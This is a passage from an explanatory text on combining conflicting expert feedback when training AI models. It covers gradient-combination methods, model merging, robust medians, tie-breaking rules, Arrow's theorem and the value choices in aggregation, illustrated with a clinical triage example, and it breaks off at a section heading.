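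Ordinary training on the average of the two losses follows the mean direction, $(1.5, 0.5)$. The family doctor's loss falls at a rate of 6, but the physician's rises at a rate of 1.

The *minimum-norm method* looks at every weighted average of the two directions and takes the shortest. The family doctor's weight is

$$c = \frac{\lVert b \rVert^2 - a \cdot b}{\lVert a - b \rVert^2} = \frac{2 + 4}{26} \approx 0.231$$

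and the physician's is 0.769, which gives the direction $(0.154, 0.769)$. Both losses now fall at a rate of 0.62. The rates are equal because the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line joining $a$ and $b$, so it has the same inner product with both. (If the formula gives a weight below 0 or above 1, the shorter of the two directions is the answer.) For any number of experts, the result is either zero or a direction that reduces every loss, according to *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018).

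The *projection method* from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* removes the part of each direction that opposes the other. The family doctor's direction becomes $(2, 2)$ and the physician's becomes $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(1, 1.5)$, which reduces the family doctor's loss at a rate of 4 and the physician's at a rate of 0.5.

If four family doctors share the direction $(4, 0)$, the mean moves to $(3, 0.2)$ and the physician's loss rises at a rate of 2.8. The minimum-norm direction stays the same, because extra copies of a direction add no new weighted averages. One physician therefore counts as much as four family doctors. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) illustrates the method with a similar case, in which four aligned objectives oppose one about harmlessness, and presents its result as fairer. That view is reasonable if the physician has a defensible standard,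 but if she has misread the messages, her mistake limits how much the model learns from four colleagues who read them correctly.

### The scale of a loss as a hidden weight

All three rules depend on the scale of each loss, which may be an accident of the code. For example, if the practitioner adds up the physician's losses on four cases but averages the family doctor's, the physician's loss and gradient may be about four times as large as they should be. The table shows the effect, with both rates in the original units:

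| Rule | Original direction | Family doctor's loss falls by | Physician's loss falls by | Direction after multiplying the physician's loss by 4 | Family doctor's loss falls by | Physician's loss falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum norm | (0.154, 0.769) | 0.62 | 0.62 | (0.8, 1.6) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Projection | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 0.5 | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

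Multiplying the physician's loss by 4 gives her more influence under the mean but less under the minimum-norm method. The minimum-norm method equalises the rates at which the experts' losses fall after scaling, and a fall of 4 in her scaled loss is a fall of only 1 in the original. A practitioner who increases the weight on an expert's loss to give her more influence could therefore reduce it.

A small gradient can also bring training almost to a halt. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the objective with the smallest gradient largely determines the minimum-norm direction. If the physician were nearly satisfied with the model and her gradient were a hundredth as long, the family doctor's loss would fall at a rate of only 0.0001, however high it was.

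One remedy is to rescale every gradient to the same length before choosing the weights. The units then no longer matter, but in the example the family doctor's loss falls nearly three times as fast as the physician's, so rescaling, too, is a choice about how to divide progress between the experts.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead divide each gradient by its loss when they calculate the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. This gives more weight to objectives that seem further from their best value, but it can lose the guarantee that the update helps every expert. If the two losses start equal and the practitioner multiplies the physician's loss by four, the weights stay at 0.231 and 0.769 while the physician's gradient becomes four times as long. The combined direction is then about $(-2.15, 3.08)$, and the family doctor's loss rises. The method is safer when all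 the losses have the same form, as they did in the researchers' experiments.

### When no direction helps everyone

A model is *Pareto stationary* when no small change to its parameters would reduce every expert's loss. At such a point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero.

When two clinicians contradict each other on a single message, the minimum-norm and projection methods can leave the model unchanged from the first step. Suppose the model chooses between "emergency department now", with probability $p$, and a visit within 48 hours, and one parameter, the log-odds of $p$, controls the choice. The physician's loss is $-\log p$ and the family doctor's is $-\log(1-p)$, so their descent directions are $1 - p$ and $-p$, which have opposite signs for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Both methods therefore give an update of zero. If the current model has $p = 0.2$, the updated one does too,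 so it keeps its existing preference for the 48-hour visit.

To change the advice, the practitioner has to choose a weight $w$ for the physician. Training then stops at $p = w$, just as a soft label makes the model match the share of votes. The practitioner can't tell from the gradients alone whether one value of $w$ is better than another.

Real feedback usually mixes disputes with requests that everyone supports. Suppose a second parameter controls the advice on messages about which both clinicians want the same change, and their directions are $(0.8, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$. The minimum-norm direction is $(0, 1)$, which makes the agreed change and leaves the disputed advice as it was. The inner product of the two directions is positive, so the projection method detects no conflict and uses their mean, $(0.3, 1)$, which pushes the calf advice towards the emergency department. The family doctor's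 total loss still falls, because the improvement elsewhere outweighs the change he objects to. A practitioner who tracks only one total per expert would therefore miss that change.

Pareto stationarity is also a weak standard for a finished model. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the minimum-norm method can end at any of the possible trade-offs, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a solution may be unacceptable on a critical task.

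*Conflict-averse gradient descent* gives the practitioner more control. Among directions within a set distance of the mean direction, it chooses the one that most helps whichever expert would gain least. That is the expert whose loss would fall most slowly, who may not be the one the model serves worst. In the original example, if the limit is half the mean's length, the method gives about $(0.94, 1.06)$ and both losses fall, at rates of 3.8 and 0.12. If the limit is below about 45% of the mean's length, the physician's loss still rises.

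### Experiments with conflicting objectives

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the mean in this method with an average weighted by the user's priorities. They also cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight, so that the correction can't favour an objective the user considers minor. They prove that training converges to points that are both Pareto stationary and stationary for the weighted loss. The correction therefore changes the path training takes, but the user's weights still determine the trade-off at which it can stop.

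They tested the method on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the researchers added a second objective under which the shorter summary always wins. The two objectives conflicted completely in 60% of pairs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a plain weighted loss generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while the new method improved both.

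In a second test, on helpfulness and harmlessness, a language model compared the method's answers with those of two alternatives across four models. The method won between 47% and 71% of comparisons when the two goals had equal weight, and between 53% and 77% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. Neither test involved domain experts. The first test's preference for short summaries is also a rule about length that no expert on a panel would defend in every case.

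Vári-Kakas and colleagues found smaller gains. They trained two small language models on existing ratings of responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. A language model then compared the trained models' answers with the best-rated ones in the dataset. Their method raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points on one model and 4.7 on the other. On each separate quality, it was only 0.3 to 1.4 points ahead of averaging the gradients. They suggest that the gains would be larger with objectives that conflict more than these do, since an honest answer is usually also truthful.

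In an older study that also supports the simple approach, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex gradient methods on popular benchmarks. The objectives were tasks such as recognising different things in an image. A model can in principle do well on all of those at once, but it can't send the same patient both to the emergency department and to her family doctor. A plain weighted sum is still worth trying first, because its weights are easy to state and discuss with the panel.

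### Averaging separately trained models

*Parameter averaging*, or *model merging*, combines models after they have been trained separately. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trained copies of one model on different rewards and then took a weighted average of their parameters. For a panel, the practitioner would train one copy for each expert and could later change each expert's weight in the average without retraining.

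After a single training step of size $\eta$, each copy's parameters are $\theta_0 - \eta g_k$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $g_k$ is expert $k$'s gradient. The average of the copies is $\theta_0$ minus $\eta$ times the mean gradient, which is the same as one step of ordinary training on the average loss. Merging after one step therefore has the same problem as the mean direction, and in the example it would make the physician's loss worse. With longer training, the merged model increasingly differs from a model trained on the average loss. According to *Model Merging* (2026), copies trained to convergence merged no better than copies trained for a single pass through the data.

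In a simple logistic model, averaging the parameters averages the log-odds, so the result is the logarithmic pool described earlier and is just as sensitive to one very confident expert. In models with several layers, the average may behave unlike any of the copies. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters. Copies with parameters $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ both give an output of 4, but their average, $(0, 0)$, gives 0. Starting every copy from the same trained model makes this failure less likely because the copies stay closer together.

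Researchers call two models *linearly connected* if every weighted average of their parameters is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) notes that few cases are known, though they include copies of one model trained on different rewards. When experts disagree, a merged model can meet this condition and still match each expert's labels much less often than that expert's own copy does. Suppose the physician's copy matches 95% of her labels and the family doctor's copy matches 55% of them. An equal merge could meet the condition by matching only 75% of her labels, 20 points below her own copy, and the drop might be as large when measured on the family doctor's labels.

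Merging models, like averaging ratings, can produce a result that neither expert wants. If one copy of a linear model rates the calf message 4 on the four-step urgency scale and another rates it 1, the merged model rates it 2.5.

### Experiments on merging

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the merging weights. For each of three tasks, they trained 16 to 29 copies of a language model, each on a different measure of quality. Another language model simulated users with different tastes, and a statistical model inferred each user's weights from 100 of that user's comparisons. The simulated users preferred the model merged with their inferred weights to one merged with equal weights in 91.7% of comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories, not counting ties and inconsistent verdicts.

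These results suggest that equal weights are far from neutral, at least when the same language model both simulates the users and judges on their behalf. They don't help a practitioner choose between users. In a direct test of six pairs of simulated users, each user preferred the merge fitted to that user's own choices, so two clinicians would probably also want different weights.

Other experiments merge models that have different skills rather than different opinions. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested merging on four families of models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only adding the versions' parameter changes to the base model reliably beat both the base model and every fine-tuned version. More elaborate methods, including some meant to reduce interference between versions, did not. In two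 of the three set-ups in *AutoMixAlign* (2025), a single model trained on an adaptive mixture of the data scored higher on average than specialist models merged by any of the methods tested.

Some combinations fail whichever merging method the practitioner uses. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that these failures were strongly related to differences in how the copies represent their inputs internally, and hardly at all to conflicts between their parameters. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that success depends on both the merging method and the models being merged, but that alignment between the models' gradients was its most consistent sign. The two findings are compatible, because gradients measure how each task would change the model, while parameter conflicts appear in the result of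 training. They suggest that merging will work worst when the experts on a panel want opposite changes.

She can also keep part of the model separate for each expert. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models with a shared core and a separate output layer for each annotator, or for each group of annotators who tend to agree. In *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), each label changes only the shared core and the parts for that annotator and the label's subject. The researchers found training stable without special handling of conflicting gradients. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026), Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues similarly model how each rater draws boundaries on medical images.

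These three projects use labels from real people, but they reduce the conflict by giving each person or group their own output. The practitioner still has to combine those outputs into one reply.

### Medians and other robust averages

*Robust averages* limit the damage that a faulty or malicious party can do when many parties contribute changes to a shared model. The *coordinate-wise median*, for example, takes the middle value of each parameter's proposed changes. If two clinicians propose $(4, 0)$ and a third proposes $(-1, 1)$, the median is $(4, 0)$. As with a median of ratings, making an outlier more extreme doesn't change the result, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating. But the third clinician's proposal also has no effect, even if the objection behind it is well founded.

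The median can even discard changes that no expert opposes. Suppose a cardiologist, a dermatologist and a psychiatrist each correct the model only in their own field, proposing the updates $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The median is $(0, 0, 0)$, so the model doesn't change. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes a similar failure with imbalanced data, where median-based rules can keep favoring the most common classes and fail to reach the best model even when every contributor is honest.

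Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which contributors lose influence in three medical datasets. Each dataset came from four or six hospitals, centres or regions, which trained on their own patients and shared only their parameter changes. With no attacker present, the median gave the least influence to contributors whose changes were furthest from the rest. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 patients in the training data. In the skin lesion data, it was the largest centre, with 53.4% of the training images. Both had about half the influence that an equal share would have given them.

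The median's effect on accuracy also varied. On skin lesions, its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across types of lesion) was 44.3%, compared with 49.6% for a simple mean. On heart disease, the median did better than the mean, at 72.8% against 70.9%, and the hospital with the lowest accuracy also improved, so unusual contributions aren't always useful.

Weighting contributors by the amount of data they hold created a different problem. A weighted median picks the value at which the weights reach half the total, so the largest skin centre alone decided every parameter. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted mean, and the smaller centres would have lost almost nothing by leaving the group. When the largest centre turned malicious, its attack lowered accuracy by 25.1 points under the weighted median but by only 3.8 under the unweighted one.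 Malkani recommends applying such weights only after the aggregation rule has removed the outliers. The same problem could arise on a clinical panel if one expert supplied more than half of the labels and the practitioner weighted the median by label count.

The hospitals differed in their patients and records, so these experiments tested robust averages on unusual data rather than unusual opinions. But the median, like a reliability weight based on agreement, doesn't distinguish a different standard from a mistake.

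*Centred clipping* is less drastic. It measures each proposal's distance from a reference point and shortens any distance above a set limit. In the three-clinician example, with $(4, 0)$ as the reference point and a limit of 1, one round gives about $(3.67, 0.07)$, so the third clinician moves the result a little. In Malkani's tests without attackers, unweighted clipping scored within 0.2 points of the simple mean on skin lesions and breast cancer, and beat it by 2.5 points on heart disease. The practitioner still has to set the limit, which determines how far a lone dissenter can move the model.

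## Tie-breaking and the value choices in an aggregation rule

Suppose an emergency physician and a family doctor each label 1,000 patient messages as "emergency" or "can wait", and they agree on 750. This 75% agreement is respectable and within the range OpenAI reported for its clinicians, but a panel of two has no majority on the other 250 messages. The practitioner needs a *tie-breaking rule*, a procedure for cases where two or more answers tie under the aggregation rule, and this rule alone will determine a quarter of her training labels.

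Ties are rare in large elections, but Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) point out in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* that they are quite likely when there are few voters, and that a vote with few voters can still be important.

### What each rule does with 250 ties

Suppose both doctors mark 150 of the 750 agreed messages as emergencies. Of the 250 disputed messages, the physician marks 200 as emergencies and the family doctor marks the other 50. The family doctor is more senior, and the current model would tell all 250 patients to wait.

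| Tie-breaking rule | Labels that match the physician's | Labels that match the family doctor's | Messages labelled "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the senior expert | 750 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Flip a coin for each message | About 875 | About 875 | About 275 |
| Keep the model's current answer | 800 | 950 | 150 |
| Take the more cautious answer | 950 | 800 | 400 |
| Ask a third expert | 750 to 1,000 | 750 to 1,000 | 150 to 400 |
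| Record a tie | 750, plus 250 ties | 750, plus 250 ties | 150, plus 250 ties |
| Drop the disputed messages | 750 of 750 | 750 of 750 | 150 of 750 |

If the practitioner always follows the family doctor, her labels are the ones he would have given alone, and the physician's work has no effect on the model.

Flipping a coin for each disputed label gives each doctor about half of the labels, but not necessarily half of the influence on the model. If the model can't tell the 250 messages apart, it learns a probability of "emergency" close to 50%. If it then always gives the more probable answer, all of these patients get the advice that matches whichever label won more coin flips (an exact tie has only about a one in 20 chance). A model flexible enough to memorise each message would instead learn the results of the coin flips, and might give different advice to patients with the same symptoms.

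Keeping the model's current answer when two doctors disagree favours the doctor who already agrees with it. A doctor who has found a fault must persuade her colleague before anything changes. This protects patients from changes based on one doctor's mistake, but it also preserves any model error that only one doctor has noticed.

Taking the more cautious answer labels 400 cases as emergencies, while the physician marked 350 and the family doctor 200. A case counts as an emergency if either doctor marks it as one, so the rule can make the model more cautious than anyone on the panel.

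A third expert decides all 250 disputed messages and has no effect on the rest, so whoever picks her has a lot of influence over the result. How much she helps depends on why the first two disagree. If they make independent mistakes equally often, disagreement on 25% of messages means each is right about 85% of the time. Settling disputes by always following one of them or by flipping a coin leaves the labels 85% accurate, so the second doctor adds no accuracy. A third doctor of the same ability raises it to 94%. Here, though, the physician gave the more urgent answer in 200 of the 250 disputes, which suggests that the two apply different standards. If so, a third doctor would add another opinion about how cautious to be.

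Recording a tie as a soft label of one half for each answer preserves the disagreement and treats the doctors equally during training, but it postpones the decision. If the practitioner later recommends the emergency department whenever its predicted probability is above one third, these patients get the same advice as under the cautious rule. If she sets the threshold at two thirds, they all wait.

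Dropping the disputed messages leaves cleaner labels, but patients will still send messages like them. The model will answer those by extrapolating from the cases the experts agreed on, and nobody will have chosen the advice it gives. If the practitioner also drops disputed messages from the test set, the model's measured accuracy will probably rise even if its advice is no better.

### Equal treatment of experts and answers

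On a panel of two doctors choosing between two labels, no rule can always give one answer, avoid relying on chance, and treat both doctors and both labels equally. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof using two conditions. *Anonymity* means the result stays the same if the doctors swap their labels. *Neutrality* means that swapping "emergency" and "can wait" in everyone's feedback also swaps them in the result.

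Suppose the physician labels a message "emergency", the family doctor labels it "can wait", and the rule chooses "emergency". If the two doctors swap labels, neutrality requires the rule to choose "can wait". But anonymity requires it to still choose "emergency", because the only change is which doctor gave which label. The rule can't satisfy both requirements, and the same contradiction follows if it chooses "can wait" at the start.

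Every option in the table therefore has a drawback. Following the senior doctor violates anonymity. The cautious rule and keeping the current answer both violate neutrality, because each favours one label for reasons unrelated to the votes. A coin toss depends on chance, and recording a tie or dropping the message doesn't give an answer. Adding a third expert avoids the tie by changing the panel, because three votes between two answers always produce a majority.

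An odd number of experts doesn't guarantee a single result when there are more than two answers. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, note that many classical voting rules are certain to give a single result only with two options and an odd number of voters. Xia reports a general condition proved by Hervé Moulin. If $n$ experts each rank $m$ answers, a rule that is anonymous, neutral and always decisive exists unless $m$ is a sum of divisors of $n$ greater than 1, with repeats allowed. No such rule exists for three experts and three answers, because 3 divides 3, or for six experts and five answers, because $5 = 2 + 3$. One does exist for five experts and four answers, because the only divisor of 5 greater than 1 is 5 itself.

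Passing the test doesn't guarantee a sensible rule. Four experts with three answers pass, because 2 and 4 can't add up to 3. Suppose two of the experts rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. Exchanging A and B leaves the panel's rankings unchanged, so a rule that treats all experts and all answers equally can't choose either one and has to choose C, which all four experts rank last. To rule this out, we can also require that the rule never choose an answer if every expert prefers the same alternative. Such a rule exists only if no whole number from 2 to $m$ divides $n$. Five clinicians using a four-step urgency scale still meet this condition.

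The five clinicians who reviewed the reply about the sore calf may therefore not need an outside tie-breaker. Two chose the emergency department, two chose a visit within 48 hours and one chose rest at home. The clinician who chose rest would presumably choose the 48-hour visit over the emergency department. If the practitioner asks everyone for a full ranking and removes rest at home, the least popular first choice, the visit would then win by three votes to two. The tie arose because she had asked each clinician for only one answer.

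When the experts' feedback doesn't distinguish the tied answers, the practitioner has to use something other than the feedback to choose between them. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves this for a very general class of problems, including sports tournaments and elections. Every reasonable tie-breaking rule in Feys's framework has a part that the input determines and a part that somebody has to add, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. He calls the added part arbitrary, meaning only that the input doesn't determine it. A medical panel's preference for caution is arbitrary in this sense, even if there are good reasons for it.

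Even when some unequal treatment is unavoidable, common tie-breaking methods produce more than necessary. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) shows that breaking ties by a fixed order of options, or by one fixed voter's ranking, is far from the best way to preserve anonymity (equal treatment of voters) and neutrality (equal treatment of options). The paper describes rules that violate these properties only on panels where every rule would.

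### Random tie-breaking

Freeman and colleagues reject fixed tie-breaking orders because they favour one option or voter, and compare several ways to break ties at random. The simplest is to pick one of the tied options at random, and another is to pick a random voter and use that person's ranking. On the calf panel, picking a random option gives the emergency department and the visit a 50% chance each. Picking a random clinician gives the visit a 60% chance, because three of the five clinicians prefer it.

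They also propose breaking ties by giving each voter a slightly different random weight and counting the votes again. The changes are too small to affect any result that wasn't tied. They prove that drawing the weights from a normal distribution is the only method of this type that treats voters and options equally and has four further properties. One is that replacing each voter with the same number of identical voters doesn't change any option's chance of winning. The method also ensures that if every voter ranks several versions of an option next to one another, the versions share the original option's chance of winning.

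The choice between random methods matters most for divisive options. In one of the paper's examples, four voters produce a three-way tie under the Borda count. Two rank option $c$ first and two rank it last. Picking an option at random gives $c$ a 33% chance, and picking a voter at random gives it 50%. A version of the random-weight method with a uniform distribution gives it about 40%.

Ties can also arise partway through a procedure. Suppose seven clinicians rank three answers, and the practitioner keeps removing the one with the fewest first choices:

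| Clinicians | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rest at home | Visit | Emergency department |
| 2 | Emergency department | Visit | Rest at home |
| 2 | Visit | Emergency department | Rest at home |

The visit and the emergency department tie for last place, with two first choices each. If she removes either one, the other wins by four votes to three. If she removes both, rest at home wins, although four of the seven clinicians rank it last. Freeman and colleagues use the same rankings to argue against removing tied options together. Their alternative is *parallel-universes tie-breaking*, which follows every way of breaking the intermediate ties and counts an option as a winner if it wins in at least one of them. Under this rule, the visit and the emergency department are joint winners, and rest at home loses.

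Random methods treat people equally only before the draw. The practitioner releases one model, so a single draw can determine the advice that every patient gets until the next update. She could also repeat the draw until she likes the result. To prevent this, she can choose the random seed in advance and tell the panel what it is.

### Ties that experts declare

An expert comparing two replies may say they are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so the practitioner has to convert the tie into something else or change the model. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple treatments: count the tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or leave it out.

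Two extensions of the model give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), an expert declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows that this shifts the Bradley–Terry formula by a constant $\alpha$, so the chance of preferring $y$ to $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z) - \alpha)$$

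In the Davidson model (1970), which *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) writes in terms of scores, the probabilities of preferring $y$, preferring $z$ and declaring a tie are in the proportions

$$e^{r(y)} : e^{r(z)} : \nu\, e^{(r(y) + r(z))/2}$$

where a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. In both models, a tie becomes more likely as the scores get closer, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes.

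Suppose experts compare $y$ and $z$ 100 times. They prefer $y$ 30 times, prefer $z$ 10 times and declare 60 ties. Fitting this one pair gives very different results:

| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap between the scores of $y$ and $z$ |
|---|---|
| A win for both | 0.25 |
| Half a win for each | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.67 |
| Leave ties out | 1.10 |
| Davidson model | 1.10 |

These gaps affect how much the chatbot changes in later training. If it starts equally likely to write either reply and $\beta$ is 2, the updated chatbot is 1.7 times as likely to write $y$ as $z$ when ties count as wins for both, and nine times as likely when the practitioner leaves ties out.

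The Davidson model gives the same gap here as leaving ties out because, with only one pair, $\nu$ can account for all the ties. With more than two outputs, ties affect the scores. If experts compare every pair equally often, the model ranks outputs in the same order as a system that gives two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). Counting each tie as half a win for each side also gives this order.

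It isn't clear which treatment of ties works best for experts' feedback. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties in reward learning, but leaves for future work datasets in which people declared the ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that the Davidson model fitted the data significantly worse than the simple treatments did, although the data were about the performance of algorithms rather than experts' feedback.

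A score gap of zero can also have different causes. If both doctors call two replies equally good, the practitioner can use either. If each doctor strongly prefers a different reply, one of them will object whichever she uses. If both doctors declare a tie because both replies are dangerous, she should use neither. To tell these cases apart, she can ask experts who declare a tie whether the replies are acceptable.

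### Arrow's theorem and model training

Some problems remain even without ties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- **Pareto principle:** if everyone ranks $y$ above $z$, the group ranking does too.
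- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of $y$ and $z$ depends only on how each person orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Rules from earlier sections violate different conditions. A flexible reward model violates independence, which is why removing reply C from the calf panel's comparisons reversed the order of A and B. Taking the majority on each pair violates universal domain, because the majorities can form a cycle. Always following the senior expert violates non-dictatorship, though it meets the other three conditions.

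Restricting the rankings that experts can submit is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an odd number of clinicians each have a favourite level on the urgency scale and like other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority preferences can't form a cycle in this case, and the median favourite beats every other level. The clinician who caused the cycle in the earlier example broke this pattern by ranking rest at home first, the emergency department second and a visit last.

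Arrow's theorem shows that any rule using only experts' rankings of three or more answers will violate at least one of the theorem's conditions for some set of rankings, though that set may be rare in practice. Experts' feedback can still be combined, and some rules can still be better than others. If experts give scores instead, averaging them can meet similar conditions, but only if one expert's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

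Dai and Fleisig argue that direct public input can work, and that the conditions an aggregation rule should meet depend on the decision. Some conditions need restating for model training because a reward model has to score outputs that no expert has seen. Others, such as a ban on ties, have no clear equivalent because a reward model doesn't choose a single winner. Dai and Fleisig also cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might require majority rule. A practitioner could, for example, use Borda scores to choose the wording of a reply and a majority vote to decide whether it should tell the patient to go to hospital.

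### The cost of each mistake

A practitioner who knows the chance of danger still has to decide how high it must be before the model tells the patient to act. Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and let $p$ be the chance of danger. Recommending the emergency department has an expected cost of $1 - p$, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Telling the patient to wait has an expected cost of $9p$. The emergency department is the better choice when

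$$9p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify acting. The threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a missed danger. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, and 5% if a missed danger is 19 times as bad.

The calculation also works in reverse. In the earlier example, Adams and Brown sent patients to the emergency department when the risk was above 10%, and Clark did so when it was above 3%. If they were weighing these two mistakes, Adams and Brown treated a missed emergency as about nine times as bad as a needless visit, and Clark treated it as about 32 times as bad. The practitioner can ask the clinicians whether these ratios reflect what they believe.

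She can apply the costs after training, by changing the threshold, or during training, by multiplying the loss on dangerous cases by nine. If a share $s$ of similar cases is dangerous, the second method makes the model predict

$$p = \frac{9s}{9s + (1 - s)}$$

which is 50% when $s$ is 10%. The usual threshold of 50% then gives the right decisions, but the model's output is no longer the chance of danger. If she also lowers the threshold to 10%, she counts the costs twice, and the model will sound the alarm whenever the real risk is above about 1.2%.

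The share of experts who warn of danger isn't necessarily the probability of danger. Suppose one clinician in ten says that a patient is in danger. If all ten put the risk at 5% and one has a lower threshold for warning, the risk is 5%. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, and danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, the chance of danger is about one in 43 million. If the tenth clinician noticed a symptom that the others missed, danger may be almost certain. The soft label is 10% in all three cases. A practitioner who applies the 10% threshold to it assumes that the share of votes is a calibrated probability, which she would need to check against known outcomes.

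### Four ways a choice can involve values

Chen and colleagues support their claim that every aggregation mechanism is value-laden partly by citing the philosopher Zina Ward. In *On value-laden science* (2021), Ward distinguishes four ways values can relate to a choice. They can motivate it, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it.

Suppose the practitioner breaks ties towards "emergency". She may do so to prevent deaths. Whatever her motive, someone could justify the rule by arguing that a missed clot is worse than a needless visit. Values may also have caused her choice without being anyone's stated reason, for instance if a company's fear of lawsuits shaped its software's default settings. The rule also affects things that people value, such as patients' health and their time in waiting rooms.

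Chen and colleagues' reason covers only some rules, but Ward's distinctions help show what is true of all of them. When experts disagree about advice that matters, any rule for combining their feedback affects people's interests, because a different rule would have sent different patients to hospital. The choice of rule may still not be motivated by values, since a practitioner may use a majority vote simply because her software does. But she can't justify how she breaks a tie between two experts from the labels alone, because they support both answers equally. She could appeal to a fact, such as the senior doctor's better record, or to a value, such as the importance of avoiding missed emergencies. Even the doctor's record is a good reason only if she also has a view about which mistakes should count in it.

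The *argument from inductive risk* supports a similar conclusion about science in general. In Richard Rudner's classic 1953 version, evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we need much stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Ward thinks the argument makes most sense as a claim that scientists need values to justify such choices.

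The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to expert labels in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In her example, pathologists re-examined slides of rat livers from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin and classified them differently. Treating borderline slides as cancerous lowers the risk of missing a real danger but raises the risk of needless regulation.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A practitioner does something similar when she asks experts for the chance of a clot and sets the threshold separately. This makes the value choice easier to see, but someone still has to make it before the model can advise a patient. Rudner had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. The practitioner faces the same problem when she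 decides she has enough ratings to rely on an estimate.

### When there is a true answer

Another objection is that these arguments matter only when experts disagree over standards. If a question has a true answer, the practitioner should use the rule most likely to produce it, and identifying that rule is a statistical problem.

Hossein Azari Soufiani, David Parkes and Lirong Xia treat voting as a statistical decision problem in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014). Their framework combines a statistical model of how votes depend on the truth, a set of possible decisions, and a loss function that measures how bad each decision would be for each possible truth. The voting rule then chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss.

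The votes and the statistical model give a probability for each possible truth, but the best decision also depends on the loss function. For example, suppose the probabilities that a patient needs rest at home, a visit and the emergency department are 40%, 25% and 35%. Three loss functions lead to three different decisions:

| Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of rest at home | Expected cost of a visit | Expected cost of the emergency department | Best decision |
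|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any mistake | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Rest at home |
| 1 for each step from the right level | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.05 | Visit |
| 5 for each step too mild, 1 for each step too urgent | 4.75 | 2.15 | 1.05 | Emergency department |

Choosing the answer most likely to be right corresponds to the first row. This assumes that sending home a patient with a clot is no worse than sending a healthy patient for a visit, which few clinicians would accept.

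The objection is still partly right, because once people agree on the costs and on how experts make mistakes, finding the best rule is a technical problem, and choosing a less accurate rule out of respect for a senior colleague harms patients. But the assumptions about mistakes can matter a great deal. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared rules based on two statistical models and found that they can keep giving different results no matter how many people vote.

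### Who should choose the rule

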